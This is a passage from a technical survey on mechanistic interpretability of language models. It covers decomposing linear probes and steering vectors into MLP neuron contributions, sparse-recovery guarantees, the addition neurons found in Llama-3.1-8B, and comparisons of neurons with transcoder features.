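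In most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would, but after rotation by R it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The match was still far from complete, since the activations of individual SAE features correlated across copies at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average after rotation. Where the activations barely vary, the fitted rotation may be mostly noise, which would make R look more random than it is. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a model with ten billion or more parameters.

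Within a single model, some coordinates do stand out. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in the test text. The kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector was also far higher than the value of about 3 expected if features point in random directions. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3.

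Elhage and colleagues found that the heavy tails remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all axes alike, which ruled out LayerNorm as the cause. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. They therefore mainly suspected Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, but did not consider the question settled.

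Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. In coordinates rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step follows the gradient exactly. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this on attention by training transformers that initially computed the same function and had query and key weights that differed only by a rotation. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

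Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the optimiser explanation on the residual stream. They trained small GPT-2 models and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (a related optimiser), and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent also learned most slowly, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much. The stronger evidence is that keeping Adam's running averages in a rotated basis removed the outliers without making the model worse.

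McCann's near-random rotations are compatible with these outliers if the alignment mainly involves a small share of the coordinates. Even those coordinates may carry little meaning, since Kaul and colleagues found that the same ones stand out whatever the input, and suspect that they are a by-product of the optimiser rather than features of the text. Like high-variance neurons, they could still dominate a truncated difference of means.

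### Splitting a probe's score over neurons

For a probe that reads the stream, we can calculate each neuron's contribution exactly. The stream at a token is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything that the layers have added, so the score of a probe with weights w and offset b is

w · h + b = w · (embedding) + w · (attention outputs) + Σᵢ aᵢ(dᵢ · w) + b.

Here h is the residual stream, and the last sum runs over every neuron in the layers before the probe. Neuron i contributes its activation aᵢ times the dot product of its output direction dᵢ with the probe. For a probe placed after layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting layers from 0, the sum has 272,384 terms.

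A neuron's contribution to the probe score is its activation times the dot product of its output direction with the probe direction. A neuron with a dot product of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.09, while one with a dot product of 0.2 and an activation of 3 adds 0.6. The arbitrary scale of Llama's neurons doesn't affect these contributions, because doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output direction leaves the product unchanged. A neuron's contribution to the gap between two classes' average scores is its dot product times the difference between its average activations in the two classes.

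A probe trained on the output of one MLP layer is equivalent to a probe on the layer's hidden activations with weight vᵢ = dᵢ · w on neuron i. The methods from earlier sections apply to v, which has one entry per neuron. But v will usually be dense, because even two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of around 1/64 in absolute value.

The formula describes only the direct contributions to the score at one token, and it leaves three things out.

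- **Normalisation.** If the probe reads the stream after normalisation, every contribution has the same divisor, which depends on the whole vector. Suppose one neuron adds 3 units along the probe and another adds 4 units at right angles to it. Dividing by the length of 5 gives a score of 0.6. The second neuron contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the score to 1.
- **Attention.** Attention can carry the output of a neuron at an earlier token to the token being scored. The formula then counts it under attention.
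- **Other layers.** A neuron in layer 5 may write at right angles to the probe and still matter, because it activates a neuron in layer 10 that writes along the probe.

A large contribution is therefore a reason to test a neuron by removing it, but neurons with small contributions may still matter.

### Building a vector from overlapping outputs

Steering raises a different problem. Here a researcher has a vector t to add to the stream and wants coefficients cᵢ for the neurons such that

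c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … = t.

Writing a residual-stream direction as a weighted sum of neuron output directions in one Llama layer gives 4,096 equations in 14,336 unknowns. If the output directions span the stream, the solutions form a 10,240-dimensional space.

A direction can sometimes be written as a sum of neuron outputs in more than one way. Suppose three neurons have output directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), and the target is the third direction. For any number k, the coefficients 0.707(1 − k), 0.707(1 − k) and k produce the target exactly.

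| Choice of coefficients | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.207 |
| Third neuron only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First two neurons only | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 | 1.414 |
| Cosines with the target | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 2 | 2.414 |

The coefficients in the first three rows all produce the target. Least squares gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and spreading the coefficients over all three neurons lowers that sum. In a real layer, it would use nearly every neuron. Minimising the sum of absolute values selects the third neuron alone. The cosines are not a solution, because using them as coefficients produces a vector twice as long as the target. All three neurons have high cosines with the target, and ranking by cosine doesn't show that the first two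 are unnecessary once the third is used.

The model does not necessarily use the shortest solution. The activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.414) both add the vector (1, 1) to the stream, so every later layer receives the same input. A probe along the target gives both a score of 1.414, but splitting that score by neuron, using the recorded activations, attributes it to the first two neurons in the first case and to the third neuron in the second.

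If a steering vector δ is a difference of means in the residual stream, the same records are enough to decompose it without a search. Let Δᵢ be the difference between neuron i's average activations in the two classes. Then δ equals the sum of all the Δᵢdᵢ plus the corresponding differences in attention outputs and embeddings. Neuron i accounts for the share Δᵢ(dᵢ · δ)/‖δ‖² of the vector's squared length, and a negative share means that the neuron's contribution points against δ. The full list will be long, but sorting it by share shows how much the top neurons cover. A vector found by optimisation has no such averages, so decomposing it requires a search.

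### Searching for a short sum

Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so people use greedy or convex methods. The section on single probes described matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction with the largest absolute dot product with whatever is left of the target. A common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, also refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each pick. The lasso instead minimises

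½‖t − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

where a larger λ gives fewer nonzero coefficients. In the three-neuron example, matching pursuit picks the third neuron and stops. The lasso returns 0, 0 and 1 − λ for any λ below 1, so it finds the right neuron but shrinks its coefficient. Refitting the selected neurons without the penalty corrects this.

When output directions overlap, greedy selection can first pick a neuron that the target doesn't need. For example, three neurons might have output directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), and the target might be (0.707, 0.707, 0), an equal mixture of the first two. Matching pursuit picks the third neuron first because its direction has a dot product of 0.85 with the target, compared with 0.71 for each of the others. Orthogonal matching pursuit needs two more picks before it can set that neuron's coefficient to zero. The lasso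 also includes the third neuron at any small positive penalty, though its coefficient approaches zero as the penalty approaches zero.

The lasso solution also depends on the lengths of the output directions, because a neuron with a longer output direction needs a smaller coefficient and so incurs a smaller penalty. As with sparse PCA, the researcher has to choose a scale. Multiplying each output direction by the standard deviation of its neuron's activation seems sensible, because a coefficient of 1 then represents a typical change in that neuron. This scaling also discourages solutions that would push a neuron to levels it never reaches on real text.

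The fit of any such sum should be compared with the fit expected by chance. If the 14,336 output directions were random, the ten best neurons would capture about 3% of a random target's squared length and the thirty best about 8%. A weighted sum of 4,096 linearly independent output directions can reproduce any vector exactly, so an exact match with thousands of neurons gives no information about the target.

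### When a short sum is the only one

A short sum would be more convincing if no other equally short sum produced the same vector. The classical guarantee uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two output directions. If a vector is a sum of s neurons' outputs and

s < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other sum of s or fewer neurons gives that vector. According to *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015), orthogonal matching pursuit will also find it, and so will basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute coefficients among exact solutions.

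To prove uniqueness, suppose the output directions are scaled to length one and two different sums of s neurons give the same vector. Their difference is a combination of at most 2s neurons that equals zero. Let c be the largest absolute coefficient in this combination. The neuron with that coefficient contributes a vector of length c, which the other neurons must cancel. Each of them has a coefficient of at most c and a cosine of at most μ with that neuron, so together they can cancel at most (2s − 1)μc. This is less than c if (2s − 1)μ is below 1, so in that case two different sums can't give the same vector. Rearranging gives the condition above.

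For n directions in d dimensions, the coherence is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). With 14,336 neurons and 4,096 dimensions this minimum is 0.013, so the guarantee covers at most 38 neurons. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.09, because some of the roughly 100 million pairs are bound to be fairly close, and the guarantee would then cover at most six neurons. A single pair of neurons with a cosine of 0.5 would reduce it to one neuron.

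*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) weakens the condition for sums whose coefficients fall off steeply. In the limit of steep decay, matching pursuit needs only s < 1/μ, which would allow 75 neurons at the lowest possible coherence and 11 for random directions. The paper also proves that no guarantee based on coherence alone can do better.

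These are worst-case results, and the worst cases tend to be very regular. The three colours from the previous section have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one colour. It doesn't cover sums of two because red plus green equals minus blue. *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ₁ minimization* (2008) finds that, for typical sparse sums, the lasso can work with up to about d/log n terms if the coherence is low enough. That would be roughly 430 neurons in a Llama layer, multiplied by an unknown constant. "Typical" means that the neurons in the sum are chosen at random, but neurons that work together in a model may overlap more than randomly chosen ones do.

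### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the best example so far of tracing directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream to a few neurons. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

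They began by looking for the part of the stream that holds the answer. Distributed alignment search, the method they used, learns a few orthogonal directions, the columns of a matrix R. It then replaces the stream h of one prompt with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where h′ is the stream of a different prompt. Training adjusts R until this swap changes the model's answer as predicted. For addition, the result was a 16-dimensional subspace at the last token, and the sum first appeared there after the MLP of layer 18.

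They then measured how much of each neuron's output direction lies in that subspace:

ωᵢ = ‖Rᵀdᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖.

A random direction would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed it. This method extends ranking by cosine from one direction to a subspace, so a neuron might pass just because its output overlaps with that of a more important neuron. The researchers therefore removed neurons and measured the model's accuracy, shown here in per cent.

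| Task | Intact model | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other layer-18 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to these tasks. The other layers were intact throughout, so the neurons do not fully explain how the model adds. The result mostly held for reworded questions. The clear exception was a version of the hours task about flight times, on which the intact model scored 39%. The model did slightly worse with only the 28 neurons in the layer (20%) than without them (23%).

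In a second experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained pairs of linear probes on the residual stream to predict the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum and T is a period. With T = 10, for example, 14 and 24 get the same values. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The 28 neurons divide into groups whose activations repeat with these same periods, and each neuron's output direction overlaps most with the probes for its own period. The period-5 group has six neurons. Multiplying each one's output direction by its activation and adding the results gives a vector whose angle roughly matches n modulo 5.

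The two neurons for period 2 show why output directions alone are not enough. Their output directions have a cosine of 0.997 within the addition subspace, so a search for a short sum would probably return just one of them. But one neuron is active for odd sums, while the other has negative activations for even sums. They therefore push the stream in opposite directions on different inputs, a difference that appears only in the activations. The pair also weakens the uniqueness guarantee. Each neuron has at least 0.4 of its length in the subspace, so this shared part adds about 0.16 to their overall cosine. Unless the rest of the two directions cancels some of that, the guarantee covers sums of at most three neurons in this layer.

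The list of 28 is probably incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues kept only those neurons, most of the new addition errors involved pairs of large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. To change the model's answers by steering along the probe directions, they had to make the probed components ten times as large as normal, and steering still largely failed on some prompts. They studied one model and only questions that require adding, so the method may not produce such a short list for a property like truthfulness.

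In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) checked whether a method that needs less compute would find the same neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability with respect to that activation. A neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output direction, so this gradient equals dᵢ · g, where g is the gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the layer. This product has the same form as a neuron's contribution to a probe's score, with g in place of w, although g changes from prompt to prompt. The 40 neurons with the largest average scores, ignoring sign, included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays.

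Shilov and colleagues also found that a model can have several short lists of neurons for the same behaviour. Six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". They removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons kept and 4.56 with none. Keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 14 gave 0.07. The layer-14 neuron was the strongest on its own, but the layer-12 neuron could replace it, giving about 0.2 together with the layer-5 neuron. A search that stops at the first short list that works would miss such alternatives.

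## Whether the neurons themselves can be read

A short list of neurons explains a probe only if a person can tell what each neuron responds to or what it does. The first systematic tests of this used image classifiers.

### Early tests on image classifiers

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, are easier to label than other axes in the same space. For each of the 256 units in one layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with existing labels for 1,197 visual concepts, and counted the unit as a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the union of the marked and labeled regions. They then applied a random rotation to the layer and repeated the count. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though a rotation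 loses no information and the next layer could reverse it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a large drop in two other AlexNets.

This shows that some axes are more readable than others, but a random rotation is a weak baseline. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's units with principal components and found the components significantly more interpretable. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units. This is partly due to how principal components are defined, since the first k hold at least as much variance as any k units. The two studies are compatible because units can be more interpretable than random axes and still less interpretable than well-chosen ones.

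### Small circuits for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested neurons by their effect on the model's behaviour. Their benchmark has four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of sentence openings for finding the important units and 40 more for testing them. The openings in a pair differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". They measured the gap between the model's scores for the matching and non-matching verb forms.

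To find a circuit, they estimated every unit's effect on this gap, kept the k units with the largest effects, and fixed the rest at their average activations. Faithfulness, the ratio defined in the first section, should then be close to 1. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the selected units, which should bring faithfulness close to 0.

Circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The remaining gap came from the attribution method, which estimates each unit's effect. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation.

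The second method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats the model as linear around the current input by holding fixed the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and the nonlinear factor in SiLU. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, because otherwise each factor would get credit for the whole product. For example, if the factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 both times, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives 3 and 3, which add up to the product, 6.

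With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so neurons did about as well as SAE features. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs and partly because integrated gradients selected the units less well.

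A small circuit can still be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 of them by hand because their automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The readable neurons clearly affect the answer, but they make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

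A similar search can start from a direction. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) computed a steering vector for expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, as a difference of means in the residual stream. They traced which neurons in later layers respond directly to this vector, and had a language model keep those whose top examples and promoted words seemed related to emotion, which left 41 neurons. Multiplying the output directions of these neurons by −4 lowered the share of conversations with high distress ratings from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change. They present this as a proof of concept, without a control in which they changed 41 other neurons. The 41 neurons were also chosen because they respond to the direction, and the neurons that write it could be quite different.

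### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Transcoders became popular as replacements for MLP layers because researchers believed neurons mix too many meanings. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which computes its activation from the MLP's input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these vectors with neuron weights.

A Llama neuron has two input vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, but at high activations it behaves almost as if it had one. When gᵢ · z is large and positive, the activation is close to (gᵢ · z)(uᵢ · z). If the two factors are similar in size, the activation's magnitude grows fastest when z moves along gᵢ + uᵢ if the activation is positive, and along gᵢ − uᵢ if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, each with a single reading direction.

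A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder has a high cosine similarity with a neuron's reading direction, and its decoder with the same neuron's output direction. The table uses a cutoff of 0.6 for both and shows results for the layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Neuron features, share of all features | Neuron features, share of all activations |
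|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of features, but they are active much more often than the rest. They are almost absent from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. Their share also depends heavily on the transcoder. For the same Gemma 3 4B layer, the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves had neuron features in only 13% to 25% of activations.

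Better evidence for neurons comes from comparing transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with about a million features each shared only about 22,000, and almost half of those were neuron features. In a pair with 32,000 features each, 78% of the shared features were neuron features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately, so even the much wider pair shared only slightly more features than that.

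Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, with the transcoder's. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all other features. The other features may still track real patterns in text, but they seem to contribute little to describing how the MLP responds. This test covers only small input changes, so it could miss structure that appears with larger ones.

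### Where neurons do well and where they fail

Using the sparse-probing method of Gurnee and colleagues on 113 tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron was a better classifier than the best single transcoder feature. If transcoders separate concepts that neurons mix, the transcoder feature should have been better. They report AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUC was 0.883 for one neuron and 0.843 for one transcoder feature. With 16 units each, it was 0.925 and 0.911. In another table in the same paper, the one-unit gap is only 0.011, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but neurons were at least as good in every model tested.

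A high AUC does not show that a neuron represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "prime factors", against phrases that contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.891 with one neuron and 0.991 with eight. They then examined the text that most activated the best single unit for each pair in the first six layers. This text contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A probe for a phrase could therefore reduce to eight neurons that classify almost perfectly, even though none of them is specific to the phrase.

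The 75.6% comes from one public transcoder. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had nearly equal AUCs but matched only 21.7% and 2.6% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% for that model's neurons, so the result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. The neurons in those MLPs matched 20.1% of the pairs, perhaps because there are so many more of them.

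Labels also become less reliable below a neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the units' highest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of a unit's larger activations, neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart.

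Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its effect on the network, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. The same problem can affect a probe. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on one token in 10,000, 1 on one token in 20, and otherwise zero. The strong activations add 64/10,000 = 0.0064 to its average squared activation. The weak ones add 0.05, almost eight times as much, but a label based on the top twenty excerpts would ignore them. Anyone labelling a probe's neurons should sample excerpts in proportion to their effect on the probe's score, as well as looking at the extremes.

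Using only strong activations preserves much of the model's behaviour when a linear map corrects the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained such a map. The corrected model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, although its reconstruction of the MLP outputs was worse. On Gemma 3 4B, the uncorrected version did badly on both measures. The linear map W replaces each neuron's output direction dᵢ with Wdᵢ, so the neurons no longer write in exactly their original directions.

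### Are the other features sums of a few neurons?

A transcoder feature that matches no single neuron could still be a weighted sum of a few neurons, which would make it useful for explaining a probe. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example in Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word, but none is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar sounds such as "ted". Two transcoder features are active only on "red" in their top examples.

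Orthogonal matching pursuit gave a four-neuron approximation to each feature's decoder. For one of them, it was

0.68 d₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 d₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 d₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 d₄₁₃₇,

where the subscripts are the neurons' numbers. The sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The second feature had a cosine of 0.78 with its best four neurons and 0.58 with the best one. If the layer's 10,240 output directions were random, the best four would reach a cosine of only about 0.15, so these matches are much better than chance. The combination also makes sense, because the neuron for colours rules out "transparent", and the neuron for "transparent" and "red" rules out other colours.

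Evidence across many features is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when a transcoder feature was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 most active units 64% of the time, and at least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 77% of the time. Both figures are far above chance, which suggests that small sets of neurons help determine when a feature is active. But when they trained a transcoder with an added reward for making each feature resemble a sum of four neurons, the 77% figure fell to 57%. The reward seems to have moved features towards their single closest neuron instead.

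They also grouped each neuron's strong activations into clusters. For each cluster, they showed a language model the top examples of the four other neurons most closely associated with it. The model had to decide which of two clusters an excerpt belonged to. It was right 76% of the time for clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering method, and 66% of the time for the transcoder with the four-neuron reward. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A few neurons can therefore often distinguish another neuron's meanings, but training features to be sums of a few neurons did not make the distinctions clearer.

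Other features look more diffuse. In a transcoder for the Llama layer with the 28 addition neurons, 87 features write into the addition subspace, and 24 of them have only a moderate cosine with any of those neurons. Ten of these 24 were active on the addition prompts, and predicting their activations required all 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the 63 neuron-like features, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 75.2%. It barely changed when they removed only the other 24, but fell to 30.6% when they removed both groups. The 24 features may therefore partly compensate for the loss of the 63.

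A feature can also be dense in the sense that it is active on a large share of inputs, and this can be part of its function. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that many dense SAE features come in pairs with opposite directions, and that new SAEs mostly stop producing them when the subspace they occupy is first removed from the activations. Some track a token's position, while others help set how certain the next prediction is. These results suggest that methods such as ICA, which look for components that are usually near zero, may miss properties that every token has. They are not direct evidence about the number of weights in a probe, because a direction that is active on most tokens could still depend on only a few neurons.

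### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Reading neurons in groups may avoid some of the problems with labelling them individually. Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing the behaviours in advance.

1. For each of ten million prompts, they scored the neurons by activation times gradient at the last token, and kept the top five in each layer.
2. They linked two neurons if they appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
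3. They divided the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons, and repeated this at six levels of detail.
4. They tested each group on new prompts.

They set aside 17 neurons that were among the top five in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts. A group then had to pass three tests within the same set of layers, based on the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. Removing the group had to raise the divergence to at least 0.7, and removing all the layers' MLP neurons except those set aside had to do the same. Keeping only the group and the neurons set aside had to leave the divergence at 0.2 or less.

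The six-neuron group for words after "an" did well on 8,000 prompts that Shilov and colleagues chose only because they ended in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the neurons set aside, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. The table shows some of the other groups.

| Function | Neurons | End of an example prompt | Top prediction before removal | Top prediction after removal |
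|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | "are" | "is" |
| Copy a name from the context | 7 | "should check the" | "Delta" | "location" |
| Promote "each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | "each" | "their" |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

The effects are much easier to describe than those of a single neuron in a redundant group, because removing that neuron may change nothing. But a group can also depend on one neuron. In the group that copies names, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

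At least one group passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. This fell to 8.7% when a group had to pass for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. A group that passes accounts for the contribution of the MLPs in those layers, not the whole prediction. With thousands of groups and many possible sets of layers, some will pass by chance. In a smaller run, groups with shuffled members passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups, so chance explains some of the passes but not most of them.

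The low coverage doesn't show that the other 90% of prompts depend on diffuse computation. The method examines only the last token, and at each level of detail it allows a neuron to belong to only one group. It also finds frequent behaviours most easily. Common phrases made up 42.3% of the groups that a language model classified, while retrieval and computation made up 3.7%. Most of these behaviours are simpler than the properties researchers usually want to probe, so it is too early to expect a similar group of neurons for truthfulness.

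Shilov and colleagues also mention Nick Cammarata's 2026 proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. This would fit the earlier example of a Llama neuron whose three separately counted meanings all concern odd spelling. It fits the neuron for "red" and "transparent" less well, unless both count as words for how things look.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

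ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate a neuron's meanings without running the model on any text. It looks for directions near the neuron's weight vector whose scores across the vocabulary have high kurtosis, which should indicate a single clear theme. In two older models, neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts did have high kurtosis, with a median at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in one model and at the 95th in the other.

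For a weight vector w, each search finds a vector v by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and staying close to w. It then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and repeats the search, up to 50 times. The results are called vocabulary channels. Together they reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95, although this is not very surprising when the search keeps each of them close to w.

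The stronger evidence comes from tests on 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote some texts that matched a channel's description and some that did not. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. In a second test, a language model saw a text that strongly activated a neuron and picked the right channel description from five options 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. FastICA applied to the weights did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence about ICA on activations, which uses many observations instead of one weight vector.

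Summaries of the channels also made better labels for weaker activations than the descriptions of Choi and colleagues did. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model picked the summaries in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top-ranked texts, the summaries had little or no advantage over a simpler method that combines top examples with vocabulary scores, so ROTATE seems most useful where ordinary labels are weakest.

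A probe on MLP activations multiplies a neuron's whole activation by one weight, so it cannot respond to only one of the neuron's channels unless other neurons help to separate them. Listing every channel would also undo much of the benefit of a short list, since thirty neurons with 50 channels each would give 1,500 channels for a single weight vector. It is probably more practical to use the summaries for most neurons and list the full channels only for those that contribute a lot to the score.

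### Comparing labels with those from random networks

Good labelling scores may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and on trained ones, and got similar automatic interpretability scores for both. A random network still receives a different input vector for each token, so some of its directions will respond consistently to a particular word or group of words. A language model can describe such a response correctly even though the network has learned nothing.

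This is a serious problem for a probe explanation that relies only on labels, and less of one for the removal tests of Arora and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues, which measure whether neurons matter to a trained model's predictions. Anyone who labels thirty neurons from a probe should therefore also score labels for thirty random neurons from the same layer, and for neurons in a copy of the model with random weights, using the same texts and judge.
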